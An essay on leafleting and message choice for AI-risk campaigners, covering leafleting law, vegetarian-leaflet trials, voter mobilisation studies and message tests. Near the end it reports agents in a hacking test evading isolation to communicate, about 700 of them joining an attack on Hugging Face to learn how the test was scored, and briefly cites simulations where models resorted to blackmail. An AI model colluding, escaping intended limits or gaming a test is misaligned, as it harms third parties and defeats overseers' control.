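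Suppose 1,000 people pass a table, 20 stop to talk and 14 of those say AI frightens them. The volunteer concludes that 70% of people are frightened, but only 1.4% of those who passed said so. The other 980 might be indifferent, late for class or so frightened that they didn't want to think about it. Andreoni and colleagues could detect avoidance only because assistants in parked cars counted shoppers at the doors. Volunteers can do a simpler count by having one person tally everyone who passes for ten minutes each hour.

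The timetable also excludes people. A campus table at noon on a Tuesday misses most people with day jobs, and a table at a Saturday market misses those who work weekends. The district matters at least as much, because American liberals and conservatives now differ widely on whether AI might end humanity. Since the audience changes with the time, anyone comparing two signs or opening lines should alternate them across hours and days. In the supermarket experiment, each combination of doors and speech had one turn on each day and one in each time slot, so that none got all the busy evenings.

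### What the law allows

American law strongly protects leafleting in public places. A local court in Griffin, Georgia, convicted Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, of selling religious literature without the city manager's permission. In 1938 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned her conviction because requiring permission to distribute any literature amounted to censorship. *Lovell v. City of Griffin (1938)*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, describes the case.

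A year later, in *Schneider v. State*, several cities defended bans on leafleting as a way to prevent litter. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a city may punish people who throw paper on the street, but may not stop someone from handing a leaflet to a person willing to take it. It also struck down a New Jersey town's rule that canvassers had to be fingerprinted and photographed to get a police permit. Cities could still stop leafleters from blocking traffic or pedestrians, and could set reasonable hours for door-to-door canvassing.

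Governments may also restrict the time, place and manner of speech, provided they don't single out particular opinions. On pavements, these restrictions must be narrowly tailored, meaning they can't burden much more speech than necessary. MTSU's *McCullen v. Coakley (2014)* explains how a Massachusetts law failed this test by keeping people off the pavement within 35 feet of abortion clinics, which made quiet one-to-one conversations difficult.

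In *Heffron v. International Society for Krishna Consciousness* (1981), however, the U.S. Supreme Court let the Minnesota State Fair confine leafleting and sales to fixed booths, noting that people could still walk around and talk to visitors. Free-speech protections apply to governments, so the owner of a private shopping mall can usually ask a volunteer to leave.

Public universities add their own rules, and a table often needs permission that a leaflet does not. Arizona State University's (ASU's) *FAC 115* (2012) opens public areas of the campus to speech by outsiders but requires them to get permission to put up furniture. It also reserves some spaces for university departments and registered student groups, even when nobody is using them. ASU's *Outdoor Events and Tabling* requires affiliated groups to request a table at least three days ahead and bars outside organisations from tabling.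 A group that reserves a table and doesn't turn up pays $25. ASU lets people hand out leaflets without a reservation on two sides of the Tempe student union. PauseAI Phoenix has advertised tabling on this campus, so the difference matters for its volunteers.

In March 2022, ASU student Tim Tizon was arrested after an argument over the spot where he was handing out copies of the US Constitution, and he was later convicted of trespassing. *Free Speech Victory* (2023), from his lawyers at the Liberty Justice Center, calls this a violation of free speech. ASU told The Washington Times (2023) that Tizon had refused to leave a space set aside for groups with reservations. The state dropped the charges during the appeal, so the case never settled who was right. Other campuses are more open to outsiders; the University of Southern Mississippi, for example, lets them reserve a free speech zone one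 to three business days ahead.

In England and Wales, councils can designate areas where people need consent to hand out free printed matter. Under the *Environmental Protection Act 1990*, someone who knowingly does so without consent can be fined up to £2,500. The rule doesn't cover leaflets put through letterboxes, distributed by or for a charity about its own work, or distributed for political purposes or for a religion or belief. A leaflet asking the government to halt AI development would probably count as political.

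Councils apply the exemption differently. The rules on Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Environmental Act 1990* page cover eight zones and the area within 50 metres of a tube station entrance, but political leaflets need no consent. Doncaster Council asks exempt groups to contact it first so that it can issue a free permit (*Consent for the distribution of free literature*). Emailing the council beforehand could prevent an argument with an officer on the day.

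PauseAI encourages volunteers to film their conversations at a table and to consider livestreaming them, but its tabling instructions don't mention consent. Some US states require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording, and a British group that publishes footage of identifiable people may have duties under data protection law. ASU requires two weeks' notice for events that use cameras or microphones to engage a crowd. Volunteers should ask before they start recording, explain where the video will appear and keep the camera off anyone who hesitates. Livestreaming needs particular care because people may already have watched a remark by the time the visitor regrets it.

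## What leaflets achieve on their own

Most people who accept a leaflet keep walking, and the volunteer can't influence them after that. The leaflet makes a difference only if the person reads, believes, remembers and acts on it, and some people drop out at each step. The invented rates below show how fast the numbers fall when a volunteer offers leaflets to 1,000 passers-by.

| Step | Share who get through it | People left out of 1,000 |
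|---|---|---|
| Take the leaflet | 40% | 400 |
| Read it | 50% | 200 |
| Come to believe the risk is serious | 20% | 40 |
| Still think so a month later | 50% | 20 |
| Do something about it | 10% | 2 |

Multiplied together, the five rates come to 0.002, or two people in every 1,000, though none of them looks hopeless by itself. Small errors compound, so someone who is slightly optimistic about each step will be far too optimistic about the result. If every rate were a quarter higher, about six people in 1,000 would act. If every rate were half as high, one in 16,000 would.

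The steps are less separate than they appear in the table. People already worried about AI don't need convincing and may only need a date and a place. Others might pass the leaflet to a friend. One of the two people who act might have done so without the leaflet.

Effects this small are very hard to detect. Two people out of the 400 who took a leaflet is half a percentage point. If 5% of people would write to their representative about AI without a leaflet and 5.5% would with one, researchers would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the most careful trial of vegetarian leaflets had 685 people altogether.

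How often people take a leaflet is the easiest thing to observe, and it varies a lot. *Leafleting Intervention Report* (Greig, 2017) describes observers' notes from three outings to hand out vegetarian leaflets. At a San Diego music festival, about 90% of people accepted a leaflet that quoted vegetarian musicians, which volunteers offered as a "message from the bands". On a commercial street in Miami Beach, about half accepted. At a Philadelphia college, an observer watched 40 people who had taken leaflets and saw only one discard theirs.

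The cover can matter too. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which assesses animal charities, passed on a tip from volunteers whose leaflets had factory farm scenes on the front. Students recoiled from the pictures, but took the leaflet much more happily when a volunteer held it with the back cover facing them. Tricks like these could double the first rate in the table without doubling the last, because someone who took a leaflet hoping for news of a band may not care about its actual contents.

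### Surveys that counted converts

The best evidence on what happens after people take a leaflet comes from vegetarian campaigning, where advocates argued for years about the results of leafleting. Vegan Outreach, an American group, reported handing out about 2.6 million leaflets in 2015, mostly on college campuses. Such leaflets, usually 5 to 20 pages long, describe conditions on factory farms and ask readers to eat fewer animal products, or none.

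In autumn 2012 two animal charities, Farm Sanctuary and The Humane League, gave out thousands of leaflets at the University of Delaware and the University of Maryland. About two months later they went back and surveyed almost 500 students who remembered receiving one. VegNews' *Leaflets Effective in Swaying Views on Eating Meat* reported that one recipient in 50 had become vegetarian or pescatarian, and that every two leaflets had saved at least one animal. *Farm Sanctuary's Leafleting Research* (2013), a post by fellow advocates, added that one student in 14 had significantly cut down on animal products, and called this "a great result".

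According to ACE, the raw answers showed that only one of 486 respondents had given up chicken, red meat and fish. Sixteen had stopped eating beef and pork, eight had stopped eating chicken and five had stopped eating fish. ACE treated these partial changes as equivalent to about five new vegetarians, or 1% of the sample, with a likely range of 0.4% to 2.2%. The range accounted for chance variation in who answered the survey, but not for flaws in its design.

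The 2012 survey's biggest flaw was that it had no comparison group, because students often change their diets anyway. In a later campus study, ACE surveyed 477 students who didn't report receiving any of the leaflets being tested. Over about three months, 12 of them stopped eating fish and four started, while six gave up red meat and seven took it up. The 12 who gave up fish were about 2.5% of the group, compared with 1% of the leaflet recipients in the 2012 survey. A survey that counts only the students who stop can therefore mistake ordinary diet changes for an effect of leaflets.

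The 2012 survey also excluded students who didn't remember a leaflet, and someone who has just changed their diet is more likely to remember one. It relied on students to describe their own eating, which people do inaccurately. In ACE's later study, 45% of those who called themselves vegetarian or vegan reported eating some meat. The Humane League later reanalysed its own survey and acknowledged that it had no control group, relied on self-reported diets, and that students probably gave answers they thought would please the people asking.

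A more recent trial would have looked like a lasting success without its comparison group. *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge* describes French university students who pledged to cut down on meat for a month. Three months later they were still eating less meat than before, but students on the waiting list had cut down by the same amount.

### How Animal Charity Evaluators changed its mind

ACE tried to make the missing comparison in autumn 2013. Volunteers on ten campuses in the United States and Canada offered students either a vegetarian leaflet or one about cruelty in puppy mills, which breed dogs for sale. Most teams switched leaflets every hour. They offered both with the words "Leaflet to help animals", so that both would appeal to the same people. Seven to nine weeks later, volunteers returned to the same spots and offered passers-by a small treat for answering a survey.

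The study relied on students remembering which leaflet they had received, and their memories were poor. Of 623 respondents, 123 recognised a vegetarian leaflet, but only 23 recognised the puppy leaflet alone. Five said they had received a cat leaflet, which ACE had invented as a test. Because the intended comparison group was so small, ACE mostly compared the 123 with the 477 who recognised neither leaflet.

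In that comparison, a net 6% of the leaflet group had given up red meat and a net 4% had given up poultry (those who stopped eating it minus those who started), against roughly none of the others. The leaflets may not have caused this difference, because people who take a leaflet about farm animals and remember it two months later probably cared more about animals to begin with. The two groups also showed no difference in how much their total meat consumption had changed. Within the leaflet group, the students who scored highest on a test for giving socially approved answers tended to report the largest cuts in meat.

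In 2014 ACE nevertheless ranked the evidence on leafleting among the strongest for any method of animal advocacy. It encouraged leafleting, mainly as a way to involve new activists, but thought undercover investigations and corporate campaigns were more reliable. The ranking may well have been fair, since other methods had even less evidence, but readers could easily take it to mean that leaflets worked.

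Aceso Under Glass's *Leaflets are Ineffective, Tell Your Friends* (2015) pointed out that ACE had judged the studies too weak to show any net effect, yet still included an effect in its impact calculator. In December 2016, ACE conceded that its report was too positive and that it had lost confidence in some of the studies. It published a replacement in November 2017 and admitted in its *Updated Leafleting Intervention Report* announcement that it had been wrong to wait so long.

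The replacement was Greig's report, which pooled six randomised trials. In the table, a negative number means people who received a vegetarian leaflet ate less of the food than the comparison group.

| Food | 95% confidence interval for the effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Red meat | −0.03 to 0.14 |
| Poultry | −0.07 to 0.16 |
| Fish | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Eggs | −0.10 to 0.07 |
| Dairy | −0.07 to 0.11 |

Every range includes zero, so the trials don't show whether leaflets raised or lowered consumption. The spread in how much people ate was about as large as the average, so each d is also roughly a percentage change. For poultry, the range runs from a 7% decrease to a 16% increase. The estimates for red meat, poultry and dairy were all increases, but Greig thought it somewhat unlikely that leaflets really made people eat more, and a true effect close to zero would explain the results just as well.

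Greig judged that each of the trials had at least one serious risk of bias. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Summary of RCF Trials Particularly Relevant to Farmed Animal Advocacy Leafleting* (2017) reports that in one trial, run at a touring music festival, 3,233 people answered the first survey and only 577 answered again three months later. If people who liked the leaflet were more willing to reply, the results would overstate its effect.

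Groups that carry out or support leafleting appear to have funded all six trials, and they had little incentive to publish bad results quickly. *The Effectiveness of Leafletting on Reducing the Consumption of Animal Products* (2018) reports one of these, a Dutch student trial run because people doubted the early positive results. Its organisers still hadn't formally released it in November 2017, and Greig suspected that this was partly because it showed no significant reduction in consumption. Biases like these would normally make leaflets look more effective than they are, which makes the lack of benefit in the pooled results more credible.

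Greig's analysis also had weaknesses, since one person extracted the data and the team hadn't settled its methods in advance. Still, *Concerns with ACE research*, a post that criticises much of the organisation's other work, judged the 2017 report good and its predecessor poor.

### What students actually bought

Researchers could avoid relying on faulty memories and polite answers by recording what people ate. *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021) used purchase records from an American college where students paid for meals by swiping an ID card and the cashier pressed a button for beef, poultry, fish or vegetarian. The researchers collected about 200,000 purchases over four semesters, from before the students received a pamphlet until well after.

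In 2019 the researchers recruited 685 students at busy spots on campus. Each student signed a consent form that didn't mention meat, then received a randomly chosen pamphlet. The treatment was *Compassionate Choices*, a Vegan Outreach booklet also used in the 2012 survey, and the placebo was the puppy mill leaflet that ACE had used. This time the researchers knew which pamphlet each student had received, so they didn't have to rely on students' memories.

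About 56% of purchases contained meat before the trial and in the comparison group. Over the whole period, the pamphlet lowered that share by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.3. In the semester when students received it, the estimated fall was 1.0 point, and that interval also included zero. A month after the handout, 12.1% of survey respondents in the pamphlet group called themselves vegetarian, compared with 17.8% in the placebo group. That gap could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the pamphlet persuaded students to become vegetarian.

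Some smaller groups seemed to change what they bought. Men bought 2.4 points less poultry and fish during the semester of the handout, and women bought about 1.5 points less beef. These effects were statistically significant only in the second month and disappeared afterwards. The researchers had planned to look at men and women separately, but they hadn't expected this pattern, couldn't explain it and doubted that another trial would find it.

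Haile and colleagues also tested whether the pamphlet worked better on particular kinds of people, but found only very weak evidence that it did. They ran 51 such tests, of which two or three would look significant by luck alone, and none held up once they corrected for the number of tests. In one, students who said the pamphlet had taught them about the treatment of farm animals didn't change what they bought, while the others cut their meat purchases by 3.6 points in the first month. The researchers suggest that the pamphlet moved people who already knew about the issue. If they're right, that would suit a volunteer who uses leaflets to find sympathisers.

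Ordinary leafleting probably has less effect than this trial suggests. A student who has signed a form and is expecting a survey has more reason to read a pamphlet than someone hurrying to class. On the other hand, the researchers' till data left out snacks and purchases on Friday evenings, weekday mornings and weekends, when cashiers didn't separate meat from other food.

Longer contact seems to have a larger effect. Haile and colleagues compare their result with two classroom trials that also used purchase records. A 50-minute lecture on climate change and health reduced meat purchases by 6.1 points during that semester, and a philosophy class on the ethics of eating meat reduced them by 6.3 points for several weeks. Reading the pamphlet takes 5 to 15 minutes, and some students skimmed it or didn't read it. But over a single semester, the confidence intervals for the pamphlet and the classes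 nearly overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Even a tiny effect can be worth having if it costs very little. Haile and colleagues assume that a volunteer hands out 100 pamphlets in an hour, which costs $22 if the pamphlets are 7 cents each and the volunteer's time is worth $15. If each recipient's meat purchases fell by one percentage point for a month, this would replace about 60 meat meals, at 37 cents each. That drop matches the trial's best estimate for the first semester, but the true effect could be zero.

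### The wider evidence on eating less meat

A single trial can miss an effect that many trials together would detect. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 studies of 112 attempts to get people to eat less meat and other animal products, with about 87,000 participants. It included only randomised trials that met a minimum group size and measured what people ate at least a day after the attempt began.

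The average effect across all the trials, which tested films, lectures and menu changes as well as leaflets, was small (d = 0.07). Appeals to animal welfare, the usual subject of vegetarian leaflets, had a smaller effect (d = 0.03). When the researchers corrected for the tendency of journals and charities to publish successes, the overall average fell to 0.01, with a range that included zero.

The average effect depended heavily on how strictly Green and colleagues chose the trials, rising from 0.07 to 0.20 when they added 22 studies that narrowly missed their standards. They also found that nine of the ten largest effects in an earlier, more hopeful review came from studies that measured attitudes or intentions instead of meals. The tenth came from a study that hadn't assigned people at random.

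Jané (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, a commissioned review, praised the openness of the data but found serious faults in the method. These faults included guesswork in calculating effects, the exclusion of small studies and the use of only one outcome from each study. As an example of the guesswork, when a paper reported no effect but gave too few numbers to calculate its size, Green and colleagues entered 0.01. Choices like this make the exact average doubtful, but even the more generous effect size of 0.20 would put the average treated person at only about the 58th percentile of the untreated group.

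### Election leaflets and mail

Political scientists have been testing printed appeals for about a century. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* traces the work back to Gosnell, who studied how mailings affected turnout in the 1924 presidential election and the 1925 Chicago mayoral election, although it's unclear whether he chose the recipients at random. Turnout is a good outcome to study because researchers can use official records of who voted instead of relying on people's memories.

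Leaflets seem to have a small effect on whether supporters vote, which is a different matter from changing which candidate someone votes for. Greig cites a 2004 review by Green and Gerber that estimated one extra vote for every 189 leaflets, or about half a percentage point, a result on the borderline of statistical significance. Townsley (2018), in *Is It Worth Door-Knocking?*, puts the average effect of face-to-face canvassing on turnout in American trials at around 2.5 points, roughly five times as much, and reports a smaller effect for leaflets. Trials of messages from political parties have had mixed results.

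In *Getting the Message Out*, Fortier-Chouinard, Bodet and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials of mailed appeals to vote and found that they raised turnout in some elections but not others, with better results in primaries. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, which reanalyzed 240 American experiments, found that mail, canvassing, calls and texts all have less effect in big elections, when voters are already paying attention and getting many other messages. Appeals to vote therefore seem to help most when people get few other reminders.

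Persuasion is harder. Kalla and Broockman argue in *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* that campaign contact and advertising are unlikely to change which candidate people choose when voters can see party labels and hear competing arguments. They suggest that advocacy groups may do better in primaries and ballot measure campaigns. Successful persuasion is more valuable than turnout because converting an opponent's voter gains one vote and takes one from the other side, while turning out a supporter only gains one.

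### What carries over to AI risk

Leaflets may change more opinions about AI than vegetarian leaflets changed diets. Giving up meat means making a different choice several times a day, often against one's own tastes and family's habits, while deciding that governments should slow AI down requires no immediate sacrifice. The failure of vegetarian leaflets therefore doesn't prove that AI leaflets will fail too.

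An easily won change of opinion may not be worth much. It may not last, and in Jain's poll, most people who expected AI to cause extinction didn't treat it as a leading issue. People can also fake an opinion more easily than a change in diet. In the earlier review of meat reduction, most of the largest effects were on attitudes and intentions, which could mean that attitudes change more easily or that people like to give agreeable answers. If researchers tested an AI leaflet by asking for opinions straight afterwards, they would probably get better results than the diet trials did, partly because people would be polite.

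Turnout trials are the closer comparison for a leaflet that invites people to a meeting, because both kinds of leaflet ask people who mostly agree already to do one thing on a particular day. If an AI leaflet did as well as an election leaflet, a volunteer would gain one extra attendee for every 189 leaflets, or about two outings at PauseAI's recommended 100 leaflets each. The real yield is probably lower, because most people feel a duty to vote that they don't feel about attending a meeting on AI.

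A leaflet meant to persuade people about AI extinction risk faces less resistance than a candidate's leaflet because it usually has no party label and no opponent handing out a reply. That advantage may shrink as American liberals and conservatives disagree more about whether AI threatens humanity. AI is also constantly in the news, so a leaflet may add little unless it tells people something they haven't heard.

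The leaflets differ as well. Vegan Outreach's booklets had room for an argument, meal ideas and personal stories, while a single sheet about AI has room for perhaps one argument and an invitation. More people might finish a single sheet, if they can follow it. In its 2014 report, ACE described a test of vegetarian leaflets that found all of them written at or above the level of an American 11th-grader (aged about 16 or 17), while the average American adult reads at about 10th-grade level. An AI leaflet full of terms like "alignment" and "frontier model" would also be too hard for many readers.

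Averages can also hide a rare success. Greig recounts that in 1961 campaigners slipped a leaflet about farm animals under Ruth Harrison's door. She later wrote *Animal Machines*, an exposé of factory farming that influenced the philosopher Peter Singer. A trial with a few hundred people would almost certainly include nobody like Harrison, so if most of the good from leaflets came through such people, the trial would miss it. But campaigners are more likely to remember the leaflet that recruited Harrison than the millions that recruited nobody. In a survey Greig cites, 8% of people who had become vegetarian or vegan named leaflets among their top three reasons, compared with 43% for documentaries and 38% for books.

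Vegan Outreach's *Leafleting and Booklet Effectiveness (Archive)* cites the connections volunteers form on outings as another reason to keep leafleting. Those connections could form even if every leaflet were thrown away. A group that leaflets mainly for this reason could choose whichever activity its volunteers most enjoy doing together.

A local group can measure how many visits its leaflets bring to its website by printing a different scannable code on each batch. It should expect small numbers. If one recipient in 100 scans the code, an afternoon with 100 leaflets will produce one visit on average, and more than a third of afternoons will produce none. If 300 leaflets produce no scans, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Scan counts leave out people who read the leaflet and search for the group by name, and include supporters who would have found the group anyway.

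## Choosing what to say about AI risk

A single-sheet leaflet has room for about one argument, and a volunteer with half a minute of a stranger's attention can't say much more. Campaigners therefore have to choose whether to start with extinction itself, the experts who fear it, something an AI system has already done, or a more immediate worry such as jobs.

Researchers and campaigners have tested all of these on people who had agreed to read or listen, but apparently not on passers-by. The results are therefore a better guide to what works once someone is paying attention than to what makes them stop.

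### Small tests of written arguments

In 2024 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tested its own list of arguments for AI risk on the American public. The group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", which is broader than extinction alone. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

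In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates were already high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. If people had been changing their answers at random, a gap this wide between raisers and lowerers would turn up about one time in 15. Some of the movement was probably people failing to reproduce their first answer, since those who used a slider changed more in both directions than those who typed a number.

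AI Impacts presented eleven arguments as reasons to think AI might threaten humanity, but one was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated the decoy third most compelling, although it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the risk. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. A visitor who calls something a good point may therefore not have changed their mind.

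In the first poll, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them, because AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Estimates rose overall once AI Impacts removed the counterarguments. The sample was small, but the result should worry anyone who plans to hand out a one-sided leaflet, since readers can quickly find the objections on their phones. One commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might offset its effect.

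The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes going out of control, including catastrophic tools and the speed of change. Arguments that cast AI as a rival, such as a second intelligent species, came next, and the argument from expert opinion came last. This order fits Quinnipiac's finding that misuse is the more common worry. However, the 500 people were split among eleven arguments, so only about 45 read each one. Perhaps nine of those raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so a few different answers could have changed the order. AI Impacts called the polls "small and scrappy" and did little error checking.

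Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported much larger shifts in a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts, which presented experts' views, the danger of AI taking its goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story in which people gradually lose control. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were "much more concerned".

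Those figures don't show that the texts worked. Nobody in the study read an unrelated text for comparison, and Wilson asked people how the reading had affected them instead of recording their views before and after, so they may have given the answer they thought Wilson wanted. Twenty of them were Wilson's friends and family. AI Impacts compared people's answers before and after reading, and found that only one in five gave an answer that had moved towards greater risk. The two studies asked about different things, but much of the gap between 79% and 20% probably comes from asking people whether their views had changed instead of measuring the change.

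Wilson's post also contains conflicting numbers. Wilson gives the share who became more supportive of regulation as 80% in one place and 81% in another, a difference of one person. He also writes in one passage that each text had 20 readers, but five volunteers and 20 paid participants would make 25. The correct number is 25, because Wilson reports that 52% of one text's readers became moderately or much more concerned, which is 13 people out of 25 but not a whole number of people out of 20.

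A more serious mistake is that Wilson takes an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 as proof that reading had a moderate impact on concern. In this study, f measures how far apart the four texts' averages were, relative to the spread of individual answers. It would have been close to zero if all four texts had alarmed their readers equally. Chance could easily have produced the differences between texts (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). The loss-of-control story scored highest on both measures, but this result only justifies testing it again.

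### Experiments with comparison groups

Larger randomised experiments suggest that reading about extinction can change what people believe, at least for a few minutes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They randomly assigned each person to see five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

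The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about 6% or 7% of the scale's range. On the third experiment's additional ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Still, five headlines are about as much text as a leaflet holds, so this is the closest randomised evidence on the effect of a leaflet that mentions extinction. The researchers asked their questions in the same survey as the headlines, so nobody knows whether the change lasted until the next day.

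A longer reading had a larger effect on some attitudes. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether people view AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, such as "thinks" or "decides". They also had 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, seven or eight pages on AI's dangers. It combined excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and research by the AI company Anthropic in which AI models resorted to blackmail in simulations.

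Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. The published averages allow a better comparison, because 718 other people were randomly assigned to read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. The table shows how each group's average changed on five-point scales.

| What people read | Readers | AI's effect on society (higher is better) | Confidence in safety testing | Agreement that humans could lose control |
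|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers of AI | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Chatbots, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Chatbots, plain wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |

People who read about dangers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, while the other groups moved slightly the other way. The researchers used statements about losing control that were harder to agree with after the reading, so the falls in the last column don't show that people became less worried. For example, one statement before the reading was that AI can influence people's opinions, and one afterwards was that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell least among people who had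 read about dangers, so the packet may have raised this worry. The gap between them and the chatbot readers was small, though, and could partly be luck.

These readers were probably more attentive than people who take a leaflet on the way to class. Hou and colleagues paid each of them $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, and excluded anyone who failed a test on the text or had a background in computer science. Their main finding was that human-like wording made no meaningful difference, so leaflet writers have little need to worry about whether to say an AI system "thinks".

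### Why a ranking can't show that a message persuades

Messages about existential risk ranked last of six themes when Trippenbach and colleagues tested what would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each theme, on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while inequality and mental health did worse.

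The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or best-worst choice. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. A message scored well if people often picked it as best and seldom as worst. People tend to give high marks to everything when they rate messages one at a time. Best-worst choice makes them choose between messages, so it is good at separating those they like about equally.

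The ranking can't show whether any of the messages persuades anyone. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to finish last even if all six are persuasive. Suppose the jobs message would get 40 people in 100 to sign a petition and the extinction message would get 30, or suppose the numbers were four and three. People could make the same choices in both cases, which would produce the same ranking. But a campaigner would be happy to use either message in the first case and would probably drop both in the second. To tell the cases apart, the researchers would have needed to ask people to sign a petition and include a comparison group that saw no message.

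Three messages are also a small sample of what someone might say about a theme. Without one very unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, the mental health theme would have averaged zero, with as many votes for best as for worst. Better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher, but the theme did poorly with most demographic groups, which suggests that wording wasn't the only problem.

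People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A volunteer who opens with jobs might therefore have an easy conversation without leading the visitor to see the threat as a political issue.

The ranking also varied with age. People aged 65 and over were the most drawn to messages about jobs and children. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came fourth of six, so that message may do less badly at a campus table than at a farmers' market.

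### Citing experts, or pointing to something that happened

PauseAI tells leafleters that arguments from authority are persuasive. Its manual for spokespeople recommends "credibility anchors", such as surveys of AI researchers and AI companies' statements that they expect human-level AI soon. The message tests give this advice little support.

Expert opinion may have come last in AI Impacts' poll because the argument included a figure. It said that experts gave human extinction a substantial chance, for example 5%. One commenter suggested that people had moved their estimates towards that figure, which for many would mean lowering them, since half the estimates were at 11% or above. If the commenter is right, the same figure would alarm someone who had assumed the chance was one in a million and reassure someone who had guessed 20%. A volunteer could ask for the visitor's guess before mentioning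 what experts think.

Which experts a message cites may matter too. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

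For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test and should have been unable to communicate with each other. They found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

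Most people in the focus groups had never heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future catastrophes no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering. But the second round's script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants and had no comparison group, so "sizable" is its own judgment.

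The break-in is still a good example for a volunteer, because it is recent and anyone can check it. A sceptic can fairly reply that OpenAI had set these agents hacking tasks and that cheating on a test is a long way from killing everyone. The best answer is that, according to METR's account of their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway, which bears on whether people can control such systems. A volunteer who describes the incident as an attempt to harm humanity would be wrong, and a well-informed student would notice.

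Citing experts has worked better on another question about AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. But experts disagree about extinction, so a volunteer can't honestly claim a consensus.

PauseAI's advice may still be right about something these tests didn't measure. Passersby have little reason to trust a stranger handing out leaflets about the end of the world, and mentioning Hinton might hold their attention for another 20 seconds even if it convinces nobody. Engagious's failed script relied on company heads, who have products to sell, so independent scientists might have done better with conservatives. In conversations with friends and family, Wilson found that citing worried experts worked on some people and less well on others. A volunteer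 should probably use experts to show that the subject is serious, then give a reason or an example that doesn't depend on their authority.

### Extinction first or nearer harms first

People who worry about extinction disagree about whether to open with it. PauseAI advises against this in its leafleting guide. Its manual for spokespeople similarly advises beginning with things people already see, such as AI writing emails, rather than with science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues go further and want public campaigns to focus on jobs, children and relationships.

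Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People also underestimate compounding growth, which makes fast AI progress sound unrealistic. And people take in information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one. All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects on communication about AI risk.

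The third reason may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people spend about six minutes writing a story, with AI's help, about how a distant problem would affect their own lives. One experiment (1,007 people) covered cuts to science funding, and the other (894 people) covered a cyberattack on satellites. In both, the problem felt closer to people who wrote their own story than to people who read one by an expert (d = 0.36 and 0.38). A volunteer could try a spoken version by asking visitors what they would do on the first morning after banks and phones stopped working.

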